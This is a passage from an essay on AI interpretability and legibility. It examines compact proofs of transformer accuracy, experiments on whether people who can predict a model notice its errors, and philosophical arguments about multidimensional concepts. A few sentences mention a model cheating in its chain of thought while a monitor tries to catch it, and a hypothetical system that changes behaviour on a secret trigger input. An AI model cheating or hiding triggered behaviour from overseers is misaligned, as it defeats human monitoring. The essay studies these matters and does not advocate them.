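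To prove that a neural network works correctly, we also need a formal statement of what it should do. For example, to prove that a network always recognises cats, we would first have to define "cat" in terms of pixels, and nobody knows how.

People can also prove things about how a model learns, which Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, his third form of transparency. For a linear model, which adds up weighted factors, they can prove that training will settle on one best solution, even for data they haven't seen yet. For deep networks, Lipton wrote in 2016, nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem. But a proof about training would not explain what a particular trained network does, for the same reason that the training code doesn't.

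### The length of a proof as a measure of understanding

If a computer can prove something about a decision tree that nobody understands, a proof alone is not evidence of understanding, though a short proof might be. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to measure understanding.

The researchers trained 151 small networks on the same task, starting from different random weights. Each network received four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs. They were transformers, the type of network that language models use, but with only one layer. A transformer gives each part of its input a share of attention, which determines how much that part influences the output.

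Gross and colleagues used the usual methods of mechanistic interpretability and found that the networks gave more attention to larger numbers and copied whatever they attended to. On average, a number got about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the input is 5, 12, 10, 3, then 12 gets about twelve times as much attention as 10 and thousands of times as much as 5. That is about 92% of the total attention, so the network outputs 12.

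Gross and colleagues then tested how much this clear explanation could prove. Each proof guaranteed that a network would be right on at least a certain share of inputs. They judged a proof by its length (roughly how many arithmetical operations it needed) and its tightness (how close the guarantee came to the network's real accuracy). They tried 102 ways of constructing a proof. The table shows three of them, with results averaged over all the networks.

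| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.07 billion |
| Use the network's general structure and try simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the explanation of attention and copying too | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The first proof requires no understanding, because it just runs the network on all 16,777,216 possible inputs. The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. Someone who understands nothing about the network needs a table of 64 output scores for every input, which is more than a billion numbers.

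The second proof relies on how attention combines its inputs. If a network gives the right answer when a 12 appears with only 5s, and when it appears with only 10s, it will also be right when the 12 appears with both, provided the last number is the same each time. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

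The third proof also uses the fact that numbers well below the largest get very little attention. It treats these numbers as a group and assumes the worst about them, instead of checking each one. In general, a proof has to assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained, so an explanation that sounds convincing but ignores something important will still produce a poor guarantee.

Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the measure responds to the quality of an explanation as well as its level of detail. The explanation fitted some networks closely, with attention depending almost entirely on the size of each number, and fitted others less well. Proofs of the same kind and length tended to give tighter guarantees for the networks it fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading mechanistic explanations from any source because it rewards both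 accuracy and simplicity.

I find the 70.2% figure the most informative. The networks were almost always right, and the explanation of how they work seems correct. When Gross and colleagues removed a part of the attention calculation that the explanation treated as unimportant, accuracy hardly changed. But a short proof based on the explanation guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy, so it could not rule out errors nearly a third of the time. An explanation can therefore be good enough for prediction and experiments but much too loose for a proof.

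Much of the gap comes from small errors. Suppose you weigh ten parcels on a scale that may be off by up to ten grams either way. The total is probably off by much less than a hundred grams, but to guarantee a limit on the error, you have to assume that all ten errors go in the same direction. In a network, one calculation feeds into another, so errors can multiply as well as add. In one proof, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why these errors don't build up in practice.

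If they are right, this will be a problem for larger networks, which have many more layers for errors to pass through. Their own networks had one layer and lacked some components of language models. The researchers also learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs. Proof length also measures only the understanding built into the proof, not how well any particular person understands the network. Nobody follows two million operations by hand, and a reader could accept a proof's conclusion without understanding the explanation behind it.

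### Do people who can predict a model notice its mistakes?

The most careful experiments on whether these abilities go together in people are several years old and used much simpler models than today's. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms.

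The first experiment randomly split 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the models gave the same rounded price for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the four groups came from how the model was presented. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

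People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, as one would expect if they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than people given an eight-feature model with hidden weights. They should have followed it more, since the model was more accurate on average than they were.

Participants then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms, so their price was much too high. People who could see the weights, including the bathroom weight that caused the error, stayed closer to this price than people who could not, so they were worse at correcting the mistake.

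A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note that pointed out the unusual apartments, and this essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. Apparently, people who saw the weights without this help had so much to look at that they failed to notice the strange apartment.

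A line of text was enough to stop transparency from hiding the model's mistakes, so the experiments don't show that it always hides them. They do show that being good at predicting a model doesn't necessarily make people good at noticing when it is wrong. Showing people more of the model didn't always help them predict it, either. The group that saw all eight weights was worse at guessing the model's predictions than any other group, including those that saw no weights. The model was completely transparent to this group, and they could have computed its predictions exactly with a calculator, but most people in an online experiment don't do that.

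### Feeling that one understands

In the first apartment experiment, people were more confident in the clear two-feature model's predictions than in the hidden eight-feature model's, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't act on this confidence, and the difference was not significant in the second experiment. The first result still raises the question of whether people can tell when an explanation has helped them.

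Hase and Bansal tested this more directly. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, so there were 39 tests, which gave 2,166 usable responses. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that judged whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They did this first without explanations and then with them. In one kind of test, they predicted the network's output for new cases. In the other, they saw a case with its output and predicted the output for an edited version.

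Earlier studies often made such tests too easy. Some explanations gave away the network's output, and if the network was usually right, students could do well by guessing the correct answer. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs so that such guessing would not work.

They tested four methods of explanation and a combination of all four. Only two results were clearly better than no explanation. LIME, which approximates the network near one case with a simple weighted sum, raised the students' accuracy on predictions about income by 11 percentage points (give or take 9) from about 71%. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised their accuracy on predictions about edited cases by about 10 points (give or take 9) from 63%. With twenty comparisons of this kind, we would expect about one to look this good by chance, so even these results need some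 caution. The experiment was also too small to rule out moderate benefits from the other methods.

In one of the failures, an explanation was correct but useless. A network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One method explained that any similar review containing "bittersweet" would probably be rated positive too. The edited review had "teary" instead of "bittersweet", along with some other changes, and the network rated it negative. The explanation gave a condition that was enough for a positive rating, but the students needed to know what would happen without it. After the students saw explanations from various methods, only 7 of their 13 predictions about this review were right.

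The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had "thought" what it did. They gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, 4.5 for reviews and 5.1 for income, although these explanations did not clearly improve their predictions for either. Hase and Bansal then checked whether students were more likely to be right when they had given an explanation a higher rating. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for income was almost the same. There may be a small connection, but the data do not show one, so a developer could have learned little from these ratings about which explanations helped the students predict.

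Tests with language models have a similar problem. Most recent ones measure whether another model can follow a chain of thought, use it to finish a problem or identify what influenced an answer. These tests are much cheaper than tests with people, and they measure what a reader can do rather than how the reader feels. But a monitor catching a model cheating shows only what the monitor can do. An engineer who finds the same chain of thought perfectly clear may be no better than Hase and Bansal's students at predicting what the model will do next.

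## Whether one system can be more legible than another

If people can be good at predicting a system but bad at noticing its mistakes, it is unclear what "more legible" means when comparing two systems. People still often make such comparisons. OpenAI called Astra's descriptions of cheating less legible than its predecessor's, and nearly everyone would call a decision tree for loans with two questions more legible than a network with a billion weights.

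Someone who talks like this may be claiming one of three things. The weakest claim is that legibility comes in degrees. This is true if a network becomes more legible to researchers when they get a better tool for reading it. A stronger claim is that any two systems can be ranked by legibility, so that a chess program must be more legible than an oak, less legible, or equally legible. The strongest is that numbers can express how far apart two systems are in legibility. The lameness scale for sheep ranks them without measuring how far apart they are, since a sheep with a score of 4 is not twice as lame as one with a score of 2.

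### Measuring a single ability

The most obvious measure is the share of a system's outputs that an observer predicts correctly. A high share may show only that the system is usually right, as with the network that tells cats from dogs, or that it nearly always gives the same output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bank's system refuses 95% of applicants and a clerk correctly predicts 97% of its decisions. Another bank's system refuses 50%, and its clerk correctly predicts 80%. Someone who knew nothing about either system could score 95% on the first and 50% on the second by always guessing "refuse". The first clerk improves on that guess by 2 of a possible 5 percentage points, or 40%, and the second by 30 of a possible 50, or 60%. After this correction, the second bank's system is the more legible one.

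The share also depends on the choice of test inputs. An observer might predict a system's everyday behaviour perfectly but have no idea what it will do on one rare and dangerous input. If that input comes up once in a million cases, failing to predict it hardly changes the share.

MacIver's definition suggests measuring effort instead. We could set a success rate, such as 80% of outputs predicted correctly, and record how long observers take to reach it. But which system counts as more legible can depend on the rate we choose. People might reach 80% on one system after an hour but never get past 85%, because they can find no pattern in the rest of its behaviour. On another system they might need ten hours to reach 80%, but get to 99% after twenty. The first system is more legible if the target is 80%, and the second is more legible if it is 95%. A target that nobody can reach on any system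 cannot rank them. We would also have to decide whether to count time spent on earlier training, since a vet may diagnose a ewe in two minutes after five years of training.

A third measure is the length of the shortest adequate description of the system. Gross and colleagues' count of unexplained numbers comes close to this. This measure requires no test subjects, but it depends on what counts as adequate. In their proofs, accepting a lower guaranteed accuracy roughly halved the count.

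The length of a description also depends on the language. A reader who knows the term needs only the five words "This program is a quicksort", but other readers need a page. Mathematicians have proved that changing the programming language alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, however long the program is. But that amount can easily be larger than the difference in length between the shortest descriptions of two small systems. The shortest description may also be very hard to read, as the example of Solomonoff induction suggested.

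These measures can disagree about the same two systems. So predicting, which looked like one dimension of legibility, already contains several.

### Better on everything

People can sometimes rank the legibility of two systems without choosing between measures or abilities. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. People can predict, explain and repair the small loan tree more easily than the third bank's large network, and can prove more about it, so the tree dominates the network and can safely be called more legible, whichever dimension the speaker cares about most.

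Dominance produces a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The loan tree with a million questions is readable and easy to check, but only the network with 61 adjustable numbers is small enough to take in. Neither dominates the other, but that does not make them equal. If they were equal, making the tree slightly shorter would rank it above the network, but the pair would in fact remain unranked.

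As dimensions are added, pairs of systems that cannot be ranked soon become very common. If predicting, explaining, repairing and proving varied independently, with no ties, one of two randomly chosen systems would dominate the other, scoring higher on all four, only one time in eight. Scoring each ability separately for users, engineers and regulators would give twelve dimensions and lower the chance to one in 2,048. Real scores are correlated across abilities and observers, so dominance must be more common than this. But adding a dimension can always undo a ranking between two systems, and it can create one only between systems that were tied on every earlier dimension.

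Linguists have met the same problem with words such as "healthy", since health depends on blood pressure, freedom from infection and much else. Sassoon's *The type of adjectives* distinguishes two readings of "John is healthier than Mary". On the first, John does better than Mary in every respect, which is nearly dominance. On the second, he is healthy in more respects than she is.

Counting the respects in which each system is legible ranks more pairs than dominance does, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out a flaw in this method in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. Two systems might both pass the thresholds for being easy to predict and repair, and both fail the threshold for being easy to prove things about. They would then count as equally legible even if one did much better on all three. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also doubt that ordinary comparisons work by dominance, because it would leave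 gaps nearly everywhere. Their doubt seems right for legibility too. If a system were far easier to predict, explain and repair than its rival but very slightly harder to prove things about, most engineers would call it more legible.

Some words have several scales but no overall comparison across them. Sassoon (2013), in *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives*, does not count "long" as truly multidimensional, because people apply it to time or to space but never to both at once. Asking whether the swing of the café's robot arm is more legible than the weights of a language model sounds about as odd as asking whether a film is longer than a road. So "legible" may work like "long" across different targets, even if it works like "healthy" within one target.

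The way "healthy" works also affects the plain claim that neural networks are not legible. Sassoon's *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy* uses a survey to test the idea that people are healthy only if they are healthy in every respect, but sick if they are unhealthy in just one. The test relies on exceptions, which make sense after a claim about everything ("everyone is happy except for Dan") but not after a claim about something ("someone is happy except for Dan"). Groups of 25 people rated how natural each sentence sounded, from 1 to 7. On average, adding an exception lowered the rating by about 0.4 for "healthy" ("healthy except for high blood pressure") and by 3.8 for "sick" ("sick except for normal blood pressure"). Most of the other 17 pairs of opposites showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

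Sassoon did not test "legible". If the word works like "healthy", a system that falls short in even one respect is not legible. The complaint about neural networks would then be true but weak, because it also applies to SAT solvers and the huge decision tree.

### Letting the abilities vote

Another way to fill the gaps is to call one system more legible than another if it does better on most abilities. Here is an invented example with three systems.

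| Ability | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | A | B | C |
| Repairing | B | C | A |
| Proving | C | A | B |

A beats B on predicting and proving, B beats C on predicting and repairing, and C beats A on repairing and proving. So A is more legible than B, B is more legible than C, and C is more legible than A. A hospital that always switched to the more legible of two systems could replace C with B, B with A, and A with C, paying for three changes and ending up with the system it started with.

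In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described circles like this in elections. A few philosophers, notably Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, accept that even "better than" can form a circle, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that most do not.

The example gives all three abilities equal weight, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden observe that dimensions, unlike voters in an election, aren't owed equal treatment, and some may matter more than others. Unequal weights don't necessarily remove the circle. If predicting has 40% of the weight, repairing 35% and proving 25%, any two abilities still outweigh the third, and all three results stand. If one ability has more than half of the weight, the circle disappears, but then the other two matter only when systems tie on that ability.

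### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one rule, and a cleverer rule might do better. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that every rule has to give up something that looks reasonable. He was thinking of people's preferences, but the proof works equally well for abilities. Suppose a rule takes the rankings of three or more systems on several abilities and turns them into an overall ranking. It cannot meet all of these conditions:

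- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If one system does better than another on every ability, it comes out as more legible overall.
- Whether A comes out above B depends only on how A and B do, and not on how C does.
- No single ability always decides the result.
- The overall ranking covers every pair and never goes in a circle.
- The rule uses only the order of the systems on each ability. It ignores the size of the gaps and never compares a gap on one ability with a gap on another.

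D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider the condition about doing better on every ability almost indisputable, and there is no reason to reject it for legibility, as long as the list of abilities is complete.

The condition about C is a little easier to doubt, but rules that break it give strange results. Suppose each system gets two points for coming first on an ability, one for coming second and none for coming last. In the invented example, every system gets three points, so A and B tie. Without C, and with one point for each win, A beats B by two points to one, even though neither system has changed and observers understand both exactly as well as before. A leaderboard that scores models by their rank has the same fault.

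Someone who cares about only one ability can let it alone decide which system is more legible. The LessWrong writer's suggestion to replace "legible" with "open to analysis by formal methods" would in effect make the ability to prove things about a system the only one that counts. This escapes Arrow's theorem, but it gives odd results for the huge decision tree and the short program about Fermat's Last Theorem.

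Philosophers have also questioned whether a rule has to work for every combination. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) discuss Michael Morreau's argument that a scientific theory could not have been less simple than it is. Similarly, a program of 17 lines could not have had a million lines and still been the same program, so a rule need not cover that case. Hedden and Nebel reply that we may not know which of two theories is simpler, and then we need a rule that works either way. They add that similar impossibility results follow even if all the facts are fixed, provided the things compared differ in enough ways. The loan trees and the networks show that the systems people want to understand do differ in enough ways.

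That leaves the demand for a complete ranking without circles and the restriction to using only how each measure orders the systems. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think these are the best conditions to give up. For legibility, the restriction to order looks especially artificial, because some of the measures also show how far apart the systems are. If observers need one hour to learn system A, two hours to learn B and two hundred to learn C, it would be perverse to use only their order.

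### Adding up the scores

Once we have scores with meaningful gaps, we can try adding them. In a second invented example, people correctly predict 8 out of 10 of A's outputs and 4 out of 10 of B's, and engineers repair two faults a week in A and five in B. A leads by 10 (8 + 2) to 9 (4 + 5). If the engineers report the same work as repairs per fortnight, the second score doubles for both systems, and B leads by 14 (4 + 10) to 12 (8 + 4).

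Hedden and Nebel distinguish three types of scale, which permit different calculations. An ordinal scale, such as a ranking of explanations by clarity, gives only the order. An interval scale also has meaningful differences, but its zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10° to 20° is twice the step from 10° to 15°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a real zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another. Repairs per week are on a ratio scale, but the choice of a week as the unit is arbitrary.

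Adding the raw counts implicitly decides how many correct predictions a repair is worth. B has three more repairs a week than A and four fewer correct predictions, so A is ahead if one weekly repair is worth less than one and a third correct predictions. Counting repairs by the week makes a weekly repair worth one prediction, which puts A ahead, while counting by the fortnight makes it worth two, which puts B ahead. If the engineers had first agreed that a weekly repair was worth one prediction, they would have given half a point for each repair per fortnight, and A would still have won by 10 to 9.

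This is close to Hedden and Nebel's main point. The usual mathematics of these problems works with bare numbers, so it represents a team that changes its unit in the same way as a team that really repairs twice as many faults. A ranking should stay the same when the unit changes, but there is no general reason it should when the team really does twice as much. Hedden and Nebel recommend working with quantities such as "two repairs a week" instead of the number 2.

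Multiplying the scores avoids the problem of units. A's product is 16 and B's is 20. If we measure by the fortnight, the products are 32 and 40, so B still leads. According to D'Ambrosio and Hedden, if all the scales are ratio scales without negative values and we cannot compare their units, a few reasonable conditions require a product of this kind. But each score can have an exponent that shows how much it matters, and the mathematics does not determine the exponents. If we square the score for predicting, A gets 8² × 2 = 128 and B gets 4² × 5 = 80, so A leads. A product is also zero if any score is zero, so a system about which nobody could prove anything would count as completely illegible, however high its other scores were.

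A further difficulty is that legibility is measured on different types of scale. Students' ratings of explanations from 1 to 7 probably give only an order, while hours of study and the length of a proof are on ratio scales. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about combining different types of scale. It assumes conditions much like Arrow's, and also that tiny changes do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking and that scales in different groups are not comparable. Under these conditions, one group of scales determines the whole ranking, and the others do not break ties.

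We could put everything on the same type of scale by treating hours of study as only an order, but we would lose information. Turning an order into numbers, for example by scoring each explanation by how many others it beats, would add information we don't have. Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject one of Khmelnitskaya's conditions, which they think fails to distinguish changes of unit from real changes. This leaves many possible rules, and they don't recommend one.

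The theorem's assumption that the scales are not comparable is also open to dispute. Hedden and Nebel find it nonsensical to compare how courageous someone is with how honest they are, but van Rooij, in *Measurement, and interadjective comparisons*, argues that methods economists use to compare different people's welfare can make sense of comparisons between adjectives. For legibility, such comparisons are often easy for someone with a specific purpose. An engineer who has to keep a system running for a year can say how many wrong predictions they would accept for one more repair a week, even if the question has no answer in the abstract.

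### Gaps, purposes and prices

The easiest solution is to accept that some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. Kareem Khalifa's well-known account of understanding seems to allow for this. On this account, one person understands why something happens better than another if, other things being equal, the first grasps more of the relevant explanations and the links between them, or has a grasp closer to scientific knowledge. If one person grasps more but the other has better evidence, other things are not equal, and the test does not determine who understands better. Applied to legibility, the test would compare how well one observer could understand each of two systems, and it would likewise leave some pairs unranked.

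D'Ambrosio and Hedden suspect that many apparent gaps are really vagueness. They imagine Bill, who has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, and a long row of possible versions of Suzy. Each Suzy has slightly worse muscles and joints than Bill and a slightly better heart than the Suzy before her. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but there is no obvious point where she catches up. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that even in the middle of the row, either Bill or Suzy is at least as healthy as the other, though it may be indeterminate which. Someone who believes in gaps would say that neither is. Either way, an engineer choosing between two such systems can't settle the matter by testing them further.

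A second solution is to choose the weights according to purpose. A regulator who must guarantee that a system never does a certain thing can give most of the weight to proving, while a support team that must fix the system overnight can give most of it to repairing. They may then rank the same two systems in opposite orders without contradicting each other.

The philosopher Christoph Kelp gives purpose a related role in his account of understanding. He thinks that complete understanding of something would be complete and fully connected knowledge of it, and that people understand it better the closer they come to this. We can simply say that they understand it if they are close enough to be likely to succeed at the tasks that matter in the context. This explains how a mechanic and a physicist can apply different standards to "She understands engines". We would still need weights to decide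 whether someone who knows a hundred isolated facts is closer to complete understanding than someone who knows thirty and sees how they fit together.

Christoph Baumberger also holds that whether someone understands a subject outright depends on context. On his account, how well a person understands a subject through a theory depends on how well they can use the theory, how well it fits the facts and how well justified they are in relying on it. Only the first is an ability. The combination of neurons that seemed to mean "God", for example, was easy to use but fitted the facts badly. A purpose therefore has to determine both which abilities matter and how much inaccuracy the observer can tolerate in return for an explanation they can use.

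The remaining option is to convert both scores to a common unit, most obviously money. A hospital might use either A, which scored (8, 2), or B, which scored (4, 5), for 100 decisions a week. A nurse has to check every decision that the staff could not have predicted, which is 20 a week for A and 60 for B. Ten new faults appear each week, and a contractor charges £500 for each one that the hospital's engineers cannot repair, which is eight for A and five for B. If a check costs £50, A costs £5,000 a week and B costs £5,500. The hospital now has a complete ranking, and it knows that B's poorer legibility costs an extra £500 a week.

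These prices are also invented, and real ones would change. If a change in nurses' pay made each check cost £30, A would cost £4,600 and B £4,300, so B would become the more legible system. The total also leaves out anything the hospital does not pay for, such as the time a patient spends trying to learn why the system put her at the back of the queue.

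## One concept or several: the arguments

Someone who says that neural networks are not legible has to decide whether legibility is one thing or several things that share a name, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they are making one claim or several. The hospital did not have to decide this about predicting and repairing, because it could compare its two systems in pounds. The commenter on LessWrong suspected that "legible" was a single label for different properties, which is one of at least five possible answers.

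| Answer | Word that works this way | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| One property | "Mass" | Different observers and tests rank systems in the same order, apart from errors |
| One relation with places to fill in | "Nearby" | Disagreements end once people say which observer, target, level, ability and resources they mean |
| An aggregate | "Cost of living" | People can measure the parts separately and agree on how to weight them |
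| A cluster of features with no shared core | "Game" | The features tend to occur together, but no single feature is in every clear case |
| Plain ambiguity | "Bank" | The meanings have nothing important in common, and two words would do just as well |

The example of "game" comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Football has a winner, but a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall does not, and patience needs only one player. It is hard to find anything that all games share, yet people learn the word easily and mostly agree about when to use it.

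The sheep example already counts against treating legibility as a single property, because the farmer probably reads the ewe better on some questions and the vet on others, and neither has to be mistaken. An aggregate is harder to rule out. A circular ranking is a problem for some ways of combining the parts, but people find the cost of living useful even though no set of weights suits every household. Whoever builds an aggregate has to say why it includes predicting and repairing but not, for example, the price of the system. The reason will probably be that both have something to do with understanding, so they still have to say what the parts have in common.

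### Tests for ambiguity

One test philosophers and linguists use for whether a word has separate meanings is whether a speaker can truthfully apply it to something and also deny it of the same thing. The south bank of the Thames is a bank in the sense of a riverside but not in the sense of a financial institution. With "nearby", a speaker can do this only by adding a place. The station may be nearby for someone at the hotel but not for someone at the airport. "Legible" seems to work like "nearby". A ewe's pain may be legible to a vet but not to a walker, and a system may be legible in its answers but not in its inner workings. Adding phrases like these would not distinguish the two senses of "bank".

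Another test is to join two uses of a word in one sentence. "The Thames and Barclays both have banks in London" is a pun. "The robot's goal and the network's weights are both legible" sounds odd but isn't a pun. This test is less reliable for technical words, because specialists get used to their colleagues' usage.

A third test is whether other languages use separate words. Where English uses "bank" for both the side of a river and the place that lends money, German has "Ufer" and "Bank". Some language might also have separate words for a legible goal and a legible mechanism, but that alone wouldn't make "legible" ambiguous. Swedish has different words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, and the English word "uncle" is still not ambiguous.

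"Legible" may have several related meanings, though probably not unrelated ones like those of "bank". People call a dog healthy, and they also call its food healthy because the food helps keep the dog well. In the same way, a chain of thought is legible if a reader can follow it, and people may call the model that wrote it legible because the text helps them understand the model. When Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and then answered a question about something else, readers could follow the text, but it didn't help them understand the model.

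### Lipton's argument for several concepts

Lipton concluded that interpretability is several distinct ideas. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Researchers want interpretability for different reasons, and some of these conflict.
2. They offer different properties and techniques as what makes a model interpretable.
3. A system can have some of these properties and lack others.
4. Therefore "interpretability" refers to more than one concept.

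The claim about reasons is well supported. Lipton found that researchers wanted to trust models, discover causes, cope with new conditions, give people useful information and make fair decisions. Even trust could mean different things. If it means confidence that a model is usually right, a good record is enough and nobody needs to understand the model. But it could also mean being comfortable handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If the model fails only where people would also fail, handing over control does not reduce accuracy.

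Lipton's example of credit scores shows how the reasons can conflict. The American company FICO used a simple type of model for its scores, partly because people could interpret it. But borrowers who know what affects their score can change it. Someone who owes $2,000 and has a credit limit of $4,000 is using 50% of their credit. If they persuade the lender to raise the limit to $8,000 and still owe $2,000, they are using only 25%. Their score improves although they are no better able to repay, so the borrower's understanding of the model makes the score a worse guide for the lender.

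However, different reasons and methods do not imply different concepts. Bakers, nurses and weather forecasters measure temperature for different reasons and may use a column of mercury, an electrical sensor or an infrared camera, but temperature is still one concept.

Lipton also finds that people's reasons for wanting interpretability have something in common. They ask for it when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about. For example, a company wants its hiring system to be legal and ethical as well as good at finding productive workers, but it can't easily turn legality and ethics into a number for the system to maximise. This common feature is only weak support for the view, which Lipton rejects, that interpretability is one concept. People could still be asking for different things, just as floods, wars and ordinary wear are different kinds of thing even if an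 insurance policy excludes them all.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step. When a network is small enough to take in but its parts have no clear meaning, nobody thinks that one of the two tests is faulty, whereas if two thermometers in the same room disagree, we assume that at least one of them is. Lipton also points out that a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to perform as well as a deep network. Engineers can still prove that the linear model's training will settle on one solution, but its inputs may no longer mean anything to a person, while the deep network's inputs may be ordinary words or pixels. So the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is true in one sense of "interpretable" and false in another.

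This is a good argument against a single property, but it doesn't rule out a single relation. "The station is nearby" is also true on one reading and false on another, but a general rule connects the readings, since each means that the distance from some place is small enough for some purpose. Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a specific definition, and a believer in one relation would give much the same advice. The disagreement is about whether a general rule also connects the definitions of interpretability.

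Sokol and Flach (2021) suggest in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that Lipton's three forms of transparency roughly match Marr's three levels, so that each would be the same thing at a different level of description. They match decomposability to the problem a system solves, algorithmic transparency to the steps it takes, and simulatability to its physical parts. The fit is poor, because decomposability requires each part of a model to have an intuitive meaning, whereas Marr's highest level is about what the whole system is for. Lipton's algorithmic transparency is about how a model learns, not the steps it takes once trained.

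### Krishnan's argument that the concept is often unneeded

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan went further and challenged the view that machine learning has a "black box problem" at all. She argued that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability, such as unexpected failures and discrimination. She also argued that there are often other ways to deal with these problems, so people can often do without the concept. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, describe her as opposing the search for a definition because it reduces every solution to making networks more transparent.

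She is right that there are often other ways. Suppose an auditor sends a bank 1,000 pairs of loan applications, each pair identical except that one applicant is a man and the other a woman. If the bank's system refuses 200 of the men and 300 of the women, the auditor has found discrimination without knowing how the system works.

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar view of medicine. He considers opacity a problem to the extent that it might prevent a model from working on new patients or prevent doctors from making good decisions with it. Instead of explaining an opaque model, one can rely on evidence that it is reliable or build an interpretable model from the start.

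But such tests cover only the cases that someone can try. Filan's system that behaves differently when it is given the factors of RSA-2048 would pass all of them. Krishnan's argument allows for this, since it doesn't require other methods to work every time. Still, those methods can fail in some of the cases where people most want to understand a system.

The argument that "legibility" is useless because it is imprecise is weaker. "Healthy" is also imprecise, but doctors still use the word, and they measure something specific, such as blood pressure, when they need a number. Imprecision does more harm when researchers don't say which measurement they mean, as often happens in interpretability research.

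Showing that a concept is unneeded doesn't show that it is several concepts. Chemists no longer need the concept of phlogiston, a substance once used to explain burning, but it was a single concept. Erasmus and colleagues also point out, in reply to Krishnan, that the existence of other solutions doesn't show that nobody should define interpretability.

### The case for one concept

The best argument for unity may be that people are surprised when an observer has one of these abilities but lacks another. The apartment experiments are interesting because we expect people who can predict a model to be good at noticing its mistakes. If the abilities were as unrelated as the two meanings of "bank", we would have no such expectation. The expectation is usually correct in everyday life. A mechanic who knows why a car stalls on cold mornings can probably also say when it will next stall and what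 to replace. The natural explanation is that all these abilities come from a roughly accurate picture of how the car works. On this view, legibility is how easily an observer can form such a picture, and the experiments show only that the picture sometimes fails to produce an ability that it normally would.

This argument counts against plain ambiguity, but a cluster concept would produce the same surprise. We would be surprised to see a featherless bird even if feathers were not part of what "bird" means. And a user can predict that a chatbot will answer a German question in German without having any idea how the chatbot works.

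Some researchers have tried to show that there is one concept by getting different disciplines to agree on it. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) began *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* with an online meeting in April 2021, to which the organisers invited 18 experts. The work covered eight fields, including law, sociology, healthcare and machine learning. They proposed calling an AI system interpretable if someone can put how it works and what it produces into language people understand, without making the system less valid.

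A lawyer and an engineer could both accept this sentence and still want different things. Graziani and colleagues give the example of a transparent car. Engineers would think of its pistons and how the parts make up the engine, while legislators would think of whether drivers know how to start, stop and turn the car. The paper's taxonomy also has separate entries for particular fields. The entry for EU law concerns giving people meaningful information about a system's logic, significance and likely consequences, which is possible without translating all its working principles. Graziani and colleagues say they don't want to impose one taxonomy. The agreement seems to me more about wording than about what would count as success.

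### Interpretability as matching translations

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer a more exact definition. It also uses translation, but it includes a test. Take an input, run the model on it and translate the result into the user's terms. Then go back to the same input, translate it into the user's terms and let the user work out the result. The model is interpretable to that user if both routes always end in the same place. With m for the model, h for the user's reasoning, t for the translation and x for any input, the condition is

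t(m(x)) = h(t(x)).

In their example, a model takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. These numbers have no assigned meaning. Suppose we translate the first input as "is a one", the second as "is red" and the output as "is even". The user knows that each object is either a zero or a one.

| Inputs | Model's output | Output in words | Inputs in words | User's conclusion |
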